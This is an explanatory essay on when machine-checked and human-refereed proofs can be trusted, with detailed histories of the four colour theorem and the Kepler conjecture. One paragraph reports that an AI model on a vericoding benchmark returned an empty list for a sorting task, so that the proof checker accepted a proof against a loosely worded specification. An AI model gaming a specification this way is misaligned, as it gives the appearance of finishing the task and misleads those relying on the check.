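# When a proof can be trusted enough to act on

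## How a proof comes to be trusted by people who cannot check it

A proof is an argument showing that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. Mathematicians use proofs to establish theorems, and engineers use them to show that a chip, a cipher or a program behaves as intended. The people who decide whether to act on a proof often cannot read it. For example, a transport official may have to decide whether to license a signalling system based on its makers' proof that it never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track at once. The proof may run to thousands of pages of symbols that the official cannot follow, so the official has to rely on other people's reports and the output of their computers.

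Reliance on such a proof can fail in three places:

- The steps. Somewhere in the argument a line does not follow from the lines before it, so the proof does not establish its conclusion.
- The formal statement, which is the theorem or safety property as its authors wrote it in a formal language. Every step may be sound while the theorem differs from what people take it to say. The signalling theorem might cover trains running in the same direction and leave out trains that meet head-on.
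- The match between the assumptions and the world. The proof might take as given that every train reports its position once a second, and in a tunnel some trains do not.

Even if every step is correct, a proof establishes only that the conclusion holds if the assumptions hold. Someone has to inspect the railway to check whether the assumptions are true.

### A sorting program that loses its data

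*Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on one specification language, calls sorting a list the "canonical example" for any such language. A specification is a precise description of what a program should do. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A programmer could deliver a program that always returns an empty list and prove that it meets the specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The customer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The specification of a sorting function in *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) includes both requirements.

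An AI model has exploited a gap of this kind. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests language models on writing programs together with proofs of their correctness, includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires that the output be in order, and that an item be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. The model returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted its proof. The proof is sound, because every item occurs zero times in an empty list, so both sides of "exactly when" are false and therefore agree. The condition looks strict, and a hurried reader would probably approve it, but it doesn't require the output to contain any items.

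Requiring the same items corrects the statement being proved, but the proof still depends on assumptions. W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist at George Washington University, pointed to one of them in a letter printed in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). A proof about a program in a high-level language may not account for machine limits such as word size, the number of binary digits the hardware handles at once. Maurer wanted a further proof about the program as it runs on the actual machine. That proof still assumes that the machine works as its makers describe.

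The same letter contains an 11-line sorting program that shows what sound steps look like. The program uses an index, I, to track its place in a list of 100 numbers. It compares the number at place I with the next one. If the two are in order, I goes up by one. If they are out of order, the program swaps them and I goes down by one, except at the start of the list, where I goes up. The program stops when I reaches 100. Because I can go down as well as up, a colleague of Maurer's, an expert in such proofs, could not work out how to show that the program ever stops.

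Maurer solved this by counting U, the number of all pairs in the list that are in the wrong order, neighbours or not, and following the quantity 2U − I + 99. When the program moves up without a swap, U stays the same and I rises by one, so the quantity falls by 1. When it swaps and moves down, U and I both fall by one, so the quantity again falls by 1. When it swaps at the start of the list and moves up, the quantity falls by 3. At each comparison, I is at most 99 and U is at least zero, so the quantity is a whole number that never drops below zero. It cannot keep falling, so the program must stop. The program also loses none of the numbers, because it only swaps them.

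### Checking by machine

Maurer thought of counting all the pairs only after he had left the colleague's office and was about a mile down the interstate, but checking the idea takes just a little arithmetic. Machine checking is possible because checking a proof is easier than finding one. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) explains that any proof breaks down into minute steps that are routine enough for a computer to check. A formal proof writes out these steps in a formal language, where each one follows a fixed logical rule. People write and check formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light.

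In a proof assistant, a small part of the program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts or rejects it. The rest of the program helps the user search for steps and fill in details. A mistake there should not get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks the result. Designers keep the kernel small so that people can examine it closely.

However, the kernel is itself software, which a compiler translates into machine instructions that run on a chip. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the check to be reliable, and *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), an attack on automated proving, includes the compiler in it. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and Lean's users encountered several in the summer of 2026. In the 1979 letters, Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia asked whether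 anyone would believe a verifier that examined its own code and returned "Verified", and why. A partial remedy is an independent check, which shares as few people, programs and assumptions as possible with the first. Both checkers can still be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong about the same proof.

The kernel examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter who or what found it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes mathematicians using lemmas (small theorems that help prove a larger one) that AI systems wrote and Lean checked. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about ten thousand of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Reviewers still had to compare the Lean statement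 with the mathematical claim.

A computer cannot simply take over checking that a formal statement faithfully expresses an informal question. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains that a mechanical check would need a formal version of the question, which someone would have to write, and the same doubt would then apply to that version. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, concludes that the verifier should check the answer and a human should check the question.

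### The social process and its critics

Long before this software was in wide use, computer scientists were arguing over whether a mechanical check could give anyone a reason to believe a proof. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that it could not. On their account, a proof starts as a message that a mathematician explains to a colleague at a blackboard and reconsiders if the colleague is not convinced. A draft then circulates, referees read it, and a journal publishes it. Readers who believe the theorem restate it in their own terms, find other proofs of it (there are more than fifty of Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity), and use it in their own work, where a false theorem might lead to contradictions.

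"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" tells of two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group produced another proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went away to consider the matter further. Opinion shifted because a second team had reached the American result, although nobody had found an error in the Japanese proof.

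According to De Millo and colleagues, people do not read, retell or reuse proofs about programs. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back the word "VERIFIED" and 20,000 lines of proof that nobody will read. The programmer does not learn how the program behaves beyond its limits and may remove safeguards that now look redundant, so any failure is massive. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

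The remaining objections concern the specification. A customer's requirement is informal and a program is formal, so at some point a person must translate one into the other without proof. Programmers also adjust the specification and the program to each other after every failure, so the two are no longer independent and their agreement counts for less.

Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, wrote in one of the replies that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a "general election" should not decide which. Lamport compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem out on some diagrams. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers. People trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research,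 went further in *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), proposing to make a computer-assisted proof more convincing by using the computer more. The proof would rely on a single run of a program, and a proof checker could check the proof that the program was correct.

The two camps disagreed less about specifications than their tone suggests. Maurer held that one can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users wanted. In practice, Maurer added, specifications usually contain more bugs than programs do. A verified program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not rule this out. Another correspondent, Richard Hill of A.C. Nielsen, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations that spent 48 per cent of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17 per cent of that time went on emergency fixes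 and routine debugging. The rest included work on changes users wanted after delivery, so the survey does not show how much work mistaken specifications caused. It does suggest that proving programs against their specifications would not have removed most of the maintenance and enhancement work.

De Millo and colleagues disagreed with Maurer about whether to believe a check of steps that no person reads. They answered that Maurer could mull over the sorting program because it was short and interesting, but that no one would do the same for a report-writing program inside an accounting package. They also saw no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as casual testing, only testimonials from the verifiers, whom they called "hardly a disinterested group".

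That complaint was fair in 1979, when Maurer put the price of verifying a two-page cheque-writing program at about $10,000. It is weaker now. Lecture notes from MIT report that proofs about Cedar, an authorization system at Amazon Web Services, found bugs that testing had missed. The complaint about unreadable proofs has held up better. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects of AI-written Lean proofs from OpenAI with Lean's main library, mathlib. Intermediate claims made the proof larger than it would have been without them in 40 per cent of the AI-written proofs, against 13 per cent in mathlib. Unnecessary steps don't stop Lean's kernel from checking a proof, but they make it harder for a person to understand why the result holds, and that person may be the one who notices that the theorem is the wrong one.

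Machine checking has also developed its own social process. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Simons Foundation that mathematicians value Lean most for letting them work with people they have never met. They build on one another's lemmas in a shared library, much as De Millo and colleagues said mathematicians do with theorems. According to *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie places machine-checked proofs within a culture of tools, experts and conventions.

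### Relying on other people's word

Most people who believe a theorem, including many mathematicians, have never read its proof. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) asked in *Epistemic Dependence* whether such belief can be rational. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim, and a layman, B, has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. B's reasons are about A's training and inquiry, and they add nothing to the case for the claim. A chain of people relying on one another in this way is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig still counts B's belief as rational, even if B could not understand the evidence, because otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more.

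Experts spend much of their working lives relying on other people for results they cannot check themselves. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reports an experiment no single person could have done. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained.

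The official with the signalling proof can ask other experts about the first ones, but this only lengthens the chain. Hardwig does allow a layman to refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, be unwilling to admit a mistake, or be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layman than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument itself and ignore the motives. A conflict of interest is therefore one of the few defects an official can find. It exists when someone who makes, checks, publishes or sells the proof has a stake in the verdict. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's view that the layman has no evidence. The official would make much the same inquiries on either view, since they concern the checkers and how they worked.

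### Whether a computer proof is an experiment

When a computer does part of the checking, one link in Hardwig's chain is a machine. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko discussed this case in 1979, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four colour theorem with a calculation too long for anyone to verify by hand. As Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Tymoczko argued that traditional proofs convince mathematicians, can be formalized and are surveyable, meaning that a person can go through them. The four colour proof is convincing and can be formalized, but nobody can survey it. Confidence in the computer's part rests on empirical facts about computers, so running the program is a kind of experiment. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first that mathematicians knew a posteriori, from experience, and that mathematics now ran the same risk of error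 as an experimental science.

Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A proof does not become a different kind of thing because it is too hard for one reader to follow, or too long for every reader. Swart (1980) likewise held that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker instead granted that calculation has an empirical side, but said it always had, whether people or machines did the calculating. Paulson, who created Isabelle, notes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) that mathematicians already trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why they should not trust some software, but denies that this makes mathematics empirical. The Riemann hypothesis was still open then, and nobody accepted the extensive numerical evidence for it as a proof.

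Part of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "survey". Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction between local surveyability, the ability to verify each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. A computer can verify the steps while people still understand the overall argument, at least where the authors have written it clearly enough to follow.

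Dag Prawitz's reply to Tymoczko is the most useful of the replies for someone who has to make a decision. Prawitz agrees that a theorem resting on a large computation is known only a posteriori, and adds that a computer's report of having found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. This comparison depends on error rates, since hand checking and machine checking both sometimes fail. An official who can read neither kind of proof can still ask how often each method has failed and whether a second check would have caught the mistake.

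## The four colour theorem, from a believed error to a machine-checked proof

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Each region must be in one piece, and regions that touch only at a corner may share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Since then mathematicians have checked proofs by hand, by computer and in a proof assistant, so the theorem's history allows some comparison of the three methods. The first proof they accepted was wrong, even though it was short enough for any mathematician to read.

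### Kempe's proof and the case of five neighbours

Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published the proof in 1879. According to *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016), a friend of Cayley's had commissioned it for the new *American Journal of Mathematics*. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one of these with the fewest regions, so any map with fewer regions would need at most four colours.

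The theorem need only be proved for maps in which exactly three regions meet at each corner. If such a map has F regions, Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of regions, borders and corners, implies that a region has 6 − 12/F neighbours on average. This average is below six, so some region has five or fewer neighbours. Kempe set that region aside, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and looked for a colour for the missing region. If the missing region has three or fewer neighbours, at least one colour is left for it.

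Suppose the uncoloured region has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Kempe started at the red neighbour and followed every path that stays on red and green regions. The regions on these paths form what is now called a Kempe chain. Exchanging red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because every coloured region bordering the chain is blue or yellow. If the green neighbour is not in the chain, the exchange turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the middle region. If the green neighbour is in the chain, a path in the chain joins it to the red neighbour. Together with the middle region, this path forms a closed loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of blue and yellow regions cannot cross that loop, so exchanging blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain turns that neighbour yellow, leaves the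 yellow neighbour unchanged, and frees blue. Kempe's argument for this case is correct, and *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* (Rutherford, 2026) gives it in full.

With five neighbours, one colour has to appear twice. Call the neighbours A to E in order, and let A be red, B blue, C green, D yellow and E blue. If no red-green chain links A to C, or no red-yellow chain links A to D, a single exchange frees red as before. Otherwise both links exist, and Kempe made two exchanges:

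- The link from A to C closes a loop that separates B from D. Kempe exchanged blue and yellow in B's chain, which turned B yellow.
- The link from A to D closes a loop that separates E from C. Kempe exchanged blue and green in E's chain, which turned E green.

No neighbour seemed to be blue any longer, so Kempe gave blue to the middle region.

Either exchange works on its own, but the two links can cross, because both contain red regions. B's chain may then include yellow regions that are part of the link from A to D. Exchanging blue and yellow turns those regions blue and opens a gap in the loop that kept E's chain away from C. E's chain can now reach C, in which case exchanging blue and green turns C blue, so blue is still not free. Making both exchanges at once doesn't help, because a yellow region and a green region that share a border may both turn blue.

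P. J. Heawood pointed this out in 1890, 11 years after Kempe's paper and after the Royal Society had elected Kempe a fellow. Heawood also salvaged part of the argument by proving that five colours are always enough. The difficult case in that proof is five neighbours of five different colours, and one exchange deals with it. Kempe's faulty step looks like that sound step done twice, which may be why readers missed the error. Peter Tait's 1880 attempt relied on an assumption about routes through maps that William Tutte disproved only in 1946.

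### Appel and Haken's proof

Kempe's argument fails only for pentagons, or regions with five neighbours. Later mathematicians tried to replace the lone pentagon with larger groups of regions, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, either directly or after some of Kempe's exchanges. The smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain a reducible configuration. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that could be this smallest one contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible would therefore prove the theorem.

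G. D. Birkhoff found an important reducible configuration in 1913, a diamond of four pentagons inside a ring of six regions. The ring can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend straight to the diamond, and the other 15 do so after exchanges of colours. A person can check these 31 cases by hand, but a ring of 14 regions has 199,291 such colourings.

The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented a method, now known as discharging, for showing that a set is unavoidable. Wilson illustrates it with a result that Paul Wernicke proved in 1904: if every region has at least five neighbours, some pentagon must touch another pentagon or a hexagon. Suppose a map breaks this rule. Each region with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. By Euler's formula, the charges add up to 12. Each pentagon then sends a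 fifth of a unit to each of its neighbours, all of which have at least seven neighbours. This leaves the pentagons with zero. No two pentagons touch, so a heptagon borders at most three of them and ends with at most −2/5, and larger regions also stay negative. The total is then zero or less, but moving charge cannot change the total from 12, so no such map can exist.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, needed 487 rules for moving charge where Wernicke's result needs one. They worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of regions by hand to show that their set was unavoidable. With a graduate student, John Koch, they wrote programs that tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility in about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working full-time would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations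 by hand. Their first list had 1,936 configurations, which they cut to 1,482 for publication by removing repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones.

Haken had already seen a proof fail because of one configuration. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if a single configuration, the "horseshoe", was reducible in a particular way. Heesch recognised it from a list of configurations that had passed this test. Shimamoto asked for a fresh computer check anyway, and after 26 hours it showed that the horseshoe failed the test.

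Appel and Haken's proof did not depend on any one configuration in this way, because if one failed, they could usually find others to replace it. Lipton, one of the three critics of program verification in 1979, recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that Haken explained this before a talk at Yale, and compares the proof to a bridge with a margin of safety. The margin protects against a configuration that turns out not to be reducible, but it gives less protection against an overlooked neighbourhood, because nobody would know that a repair was needed.

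### Referees, rumours and corrections

Appel and Haken had five weeks to check their work before Appel left for a sabbatical in France, and they suspected that rivals were close behind. Their children helped. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and those took another five days to fix. Haken took the ease of the repairs as a sign of the proof's "incredible stability", though the count also shows that careful authors can leave hundreds of mistakes in a long case analysis.

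Appel and Haken sent the paper to the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* mainly because they wanted to suggest the referees, which could reasonably make an outsider suspicious. But Frank Allaire, whom they chose for the computer part, had no stake in their success. He had expected to finish his own proof within months and had better methods for testing reducibility. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging part in France, where Appel spent much of his sabbatical going through it with him step by step. This may have made Mayer's reading more thorough, but it also made it less independent, because Appel was there to answer each doubt.

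When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, the audience gave it what one report called "polite applause". Many were uneasy about the thousand hours of computing and suggested, or perhaps hoped, that the printouts contained an error. One head of department would not let Appel and Haken meet graduate students, on the grounds that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof. In the same period, Tymoczko argued that the theorem rested on an experiment.

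The mistakes readers found were in work done by people. Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, checked part of the details and found an error that took Haken two weeks to correct. One configuration was also drawn incorrectly. By the early 1980s there were rumours of a serious flaw, and in 1986 the editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to reply. They answered that people had misunderstood Schmidt's results, and explained the error and how it was fixed. In 1989 they published *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable*, a 741-page book that corrected the known errors and printed the supporting pages previously available only on microfiche.

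Wilson reports that nobody has found a significant error in the proof beyond these. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few people looked at all of it. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, calls checking the discharging rules an immense task and says that apparently no one has made a full independent check.

### A second proof instead of a second reading

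In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas decided to settle the matter for their own peace of mind. In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996), they accept that reliance on a computer may be a "necessary evil". They were more disturbed that the part of the old proof meant for human readers was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They started reading the old proof but soon gave up. Testing its configurations would have meant writing a good deal of software and typing in descriptions of 1,478 graphs, and this was not the most controversial part of the proof. They decided it would be easier and more fun to invent their own proof, which took them a year.

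Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas used an unavoidable set of 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, compared with Appel and Haken's 487 rules. They never had to look further from a region than its neighbours' neighbours. This spared them configurations that wrap around and meet themselves, which had caused Appel and Haken a lot of trouble. A computer also did most of the checking that had previously been done by hand. The main cases of the discharging argument run to about 13,000 lines, which a computer could check in about 20 minutes. Testing the configurations took about three hours on a workstation of the time. They did this with two independent programs, which also computed some numbers that could be compared. They made the programs and data public.

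Robertson and colleagues conceded that they had not proved their compiler correct or their hardware infallible. They argued that the same computer error was far less likely to appear on every machine and compiler than a person was to make a mistake checking as many cases. This is a good answer to the problem of faulty machines, but not to a mistake in the program itself, which every machine would repeat. Having two programs reduces this risk for the configurations, although two programmers can misunderstand a definition in the same way.

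Both proofs follow a strategy that goes back to Kempe, which is to find an unavoidable set of reducible configurations. Both also use Euler's formula, discharging, and Birkhoff's results on what the smallest counterexample must look like, and both need a computer to test reducibility. The new discharging rules grew out of a method by Mayer, who had refereed the old rules. A mistake in what the proofs share would have undermined both. But the configurations, rules and programs were new, and an error could most easily have gone unnoticed in these long parts.

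A new proof is good evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence that the earlier proof was sound, since a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. Lipton tends to think that Appel and Haken's proof was correct, but mentions that some mathematicians believe the 1990s proof was the first complete one. Whether the earlier proof was sound hardly matters to someone who wants to use the theorem, though it would matter to someone deciding whether to trust Appel and Haken's method on another problem.

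Steinberger later gave a proof that removed one more thing to check. The earlier sets include configurations that are reducible only if one replaces them with something smaller, and someone must then verify that the result is still a legitimate map. Steinberger's configurations need no replacement, which makes the argument simpler, but there are about 2,800 of them, so the computation takes longer.

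### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, was still not satisfied with either proof, because people could check the text but not the code, and running the same code again cannot reveal a programmer's error (Gonthier 2008, *Formal Proof*). In 2000 his project produced a formal proof that part of the 1990s code was correct, but this left open whether the statement proved about the code was the right one. The only way to settle this was to formalise the whole theorem, so that the statement about the code became one step in a proof of something people could recognise. The project finished this in 2005, using Coq (now Rocq), and the result came close to what McCarthy had proposed in 1986.

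Gonthier wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved inside Coq that whenever the program answers "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then ran the program on each of the 633 configurations, some of which involve about 20 million cases, so it did not have to write out every case as a separate series of steps. Gonthier took the list of configurations from Robertson and colleagues, but he did not have to trust them, because an unsuitable list would have made the check fail.

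The formal proof also included steps that the earlier proof had left for people to work out by hand. The computer files from the 1990s did not cover discharging around pentagons and hexagons, so Gonthier wrote new proofs for these. The older program relied on a "folklore" theorem, which specialists use without a written proof, to show that a whole configuration fits into a map when its central part does. Gonthier proved a version of this theorem too.

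The complete proof has some 60,000 lines. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, says that people may read them for insight or entertainment but need not review them for correctness. What a reader does need to review is the formal statement and the definitions behind it. In the 2008 account these amount to about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. The main definitions are:

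- A map is a collection of regions of the plane that do not overlap, and in a simple map each region is open (it doesn't include its own border) and in one piece.
- A corner is a point that lies in or on the border of at least three regions.
- Two regions are adjacent if their borders share a point that is not a corner.

Small changes to these lines would make the theorem false. Suppose a square is divided into four smaller squares that meet at its centre. If touching at a corner counted as adjacency, all four would need different colours, and the area outside would need a fifth. A map can also need more than four colours if its countries have detached provinces. The axioms for the real numbers carry another risk, because if they contradicted each other, they could be used to prove anything. Gonthier therefore constructed numbers within Coq that satisfy them.

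The hardest part to formalise was the fact that a closed loop has an inside and an outside, which Kempe's argument for four neighbours depends on. This is obvious in a drawing, but its general form, the Jordan curve theorem, is difficult to prove. Most accounts of the four colour theorem combine such drawings with reasoning about which regions touch. A list of which regions touch does not record the order of the neighbours around each region, so Gonthier needed another way to express that a map is flat.

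Gonthier used a structure called a hypermap. In an ordinary map each border counts as two "darts", one for each end. Three functions, e, n and f, each take a dart to another dart: e switches between the two ends of a border, n moves around a corner, and f moves around a region. Applying all three in turn leads back to the starting dart. Let D be the number of darts, C the number of separate pieces of the map, and E, N and F the numbers of cycles that the three functions make. The map is planar, meaning that it can be drawn flat, if

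E + N + F = D + 2C.

A single line with two ends has two darts, one edge, two corners and one region around it, so both sides equal 4. Two loops on a doughnut that cross once, one going through the hole and the other around it, have four darts, two edges, one corner and one region. The left side is 4 and the right side is 6, so this map is not planar. A computer can therefore check whether a map is planar by counting, without a picture. Gonthier still had to prove a counterpart of the Jordan curve theorem for hypermaps. Working out this theory took a few years, while the enormous reducibility computation took a few months of part-time work.

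Gonthier first proved the theorem only for hypermaps. A sceptic would have had to understand about 5,000 lines of definitions and combinatorics to be sure what that version meant. The link to ordinary maps in the plane was an afterthought, but it cut the required reading to about 140 lines.

Rutherford describes Coq's small kernel as the only component anyone has to trust in order to trust the proof. Gonthier's list of trusted components is longer: the processor, the operating system, Coq and its compiler. These are all general-purpose products that other people test on other work, so a fault in them has more chances to be found than one in a program written for a single theorem. Coq can also record the logical steps for another program to check, but the record leaves out the computations, so that program would have to repeat them.

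### What an outsider could check

In 1885 an outsider who wanted to rely on the theorem could have learned that a journal had published Kempe's proof and that no one had objected. In 1977 an outsider who asked about the referees would have found that a competitor had examined the computer part, but that the discharging had no comparable check. By the late 1990s there was a second team with little reason to protect the first, and anyone with a home computer could rerun the second team's programs. Since 2005 an outsider has needed only to trust some widely used software and find someone who can read roughly 140 lines of definitions, which use standard undergraduate mathematics and require no knowledge of discharging.

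Newer proofs do not always meet this standard. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, use more than 8,200 configurations to get a much faster method of colouring maps. Their checks are ordinary C++ programs, which they have published. The programs run in a couple of hours on a 256-core computer. They explain that because the computation is much larger than Gonthier's, a formal proof would need a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries. They also had Google's Gemini check the proof, but note that this does not guarantee the proof is correct.

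None of these proofs explains why four colours are enough. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that in Appel and Haken's proof the answer looks like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because there happens to be an unavoidable set of reducible configurations and the proof exhibits one. His complaint still applies after the number of configurations was cut from 1,482 to 633 and Coq checked them. According to Lipton, Paul Cohen and other leading mathematicians argued at a Royal Society meeting in 2004 that the purpose of a proof is to give insight, not to check that something is true. Gonthier's work partly answers them, since having to spell out every step led to a new description of planarity. But an explanation short enough to read will need new ideas, because a map built by E. F. Moore shows that any proof using the present approach must include a configuration with a ring of at least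 12 regions, and a ring of 12 has 22,144 colourings.

Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true doesn't need an explanation of why. An explanation matters more when the problem changes, because a list of configurations that works for flat maps reveals little about other surfaces. The 2026 proof makes some progress here. Its configurations also appear in parts of a map where every region has six neighbours, and the researchers hope to use them for maps on a doughnut. One of them, Carsten Thomassen, told Quanta Magazine (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026) that he would still like a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

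## The Kepler conjecture and the referees who were 99 per cent certain

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted this in 1611, in a booklet about snowflakes. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that relied on far more computer code than the 1990s proof of the four colour theorem. Twelve referees worked for years but could not certify it. Hales then organised a formal proof, which an international team completed in 2014.

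Mathematicians call the pyramid the face-centred cubic packing, because it repeats a cube with a ball at each corner and another in the middle of each face. The cube contains an eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball, which adds up to four balls. If the balls have radius 1, they touch along the diagonal of a face, so the diagonal is 4 and the side of the cube is 2√2. The four balls together have a volume of 16π/3 and the cube has a volume of 16√2, so the balls fill π/√18 of the cube, or about 74.05 per cent.

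A packing can exceed this figure in one place. As Jeffrey Lagarias explains in the introduction to *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011), twelve balls can surround a thirteenth so that the points closer to the middle ball than to any other form a regular dodecahedron. The middle ball fills about 75.47 per cent of that dodecahedron. Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space without gaps, so there must be looser regions nearby, and a proof has to show that these always cancel the gain. In 1953 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth proposed doing this by studying one ball and a limited number of neighbours. He later suggested that computers might manage the calculation.

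### Hsiang's claim

Wu-Yi Hsiang, of the University of California, Berkeley, announced a proof along these lines in 1990 and submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals. The reviewers found difficulties. Hsiang then submitted the paper to the *International Journal of Mathematics* rather than sending the *Annals* a revision. The journal published a 93-page version in 1993, about a year after receiving it, which Lagarias calls a rapid review for such a long and complex paper.

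Hales and three other mathematicians objected to Hsiang's published proof, and in 1994 Hales printed explicit counterexamples to parts of it. Hsiang stood by the paper, but most mathematicians did not believe the proof was valid, according to Szpiro's *Proving the Proof* (2006). Hales had a stake in the dispute because he was working on his own proof. An outsider could have seen little beyond the rivalry, but other mathematicians could check the counterexamples without trusting Hales.

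In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2022) recalls that the research area was "toxic" for a few years. He hoped this history would lead a journal to publish his own proof quickly. The referees could equally take it as a reason to go slowly, since a respected mathematician had already published a faulty proof of the same conjecture.

### How the 1998 proof works

Hales and Ferguson divided space into regions, one for each ball, using a rule that gives a tightly surrounded ball some of the empty space from others nearby. They needed 49 pages to state the rule and the method of scoring a region. If no region scores better than the regions in the pyramid, no packing is denser than the pyramid. This reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to about 40, but 40 balls have about 120 coordinates, too many for a computer to search directly.

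To break up the search, they represented each cluster of balls as a graph, a diagram of dots joined by lines, that showed which balls were close together. They proved that the graph of any cluster that beats the pyramid must meet a long list of conditions. They called graphs that meet these conditions "tame", and a Java program listed 5,128 of them. Hales and Ferguson then had to show that no arrangement of real balls with any of these graphs could be a counterexample.

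They did this with about 100,000 linear programs, which are problems whose constraints only add up multiples of the unknowns. Computers solve these quickly, but the constraints on real balls are more complicated, so Hales and Ferguson replaced them with looser linear ones. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose a number x must satisfy x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If we replace x² with a new unknown y and require only that y ≥ 4, then x + y must be at most 3 and also at least 6, which is impossible. Loosening the constraints can only add solutions, so if the looser problem has none, neither does the original.

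The proof also needs about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, with up to six variables each, because a tetrahedron has six edges. A computer cannot try every value of a variable, so Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges. For example, suppose we want to show that x is greater than arctan x for every x from 1 to 2. Here x is at least 1 and arctan x is at most 1.11, so the difference is at least −0.11, which is not enough to prove the inequality. Cutting the range at 1.5 gives bounds that are enough. On the lower half, arctan x is at most 0.99, so the difference is at least 0.01. On the upper half, the difference is at least 1.5 − 1.11, or 0.39. Where the two sides of an inequality are nearly equal, the computer has to make many cuts, and with six variables the number of pieces grows fast.

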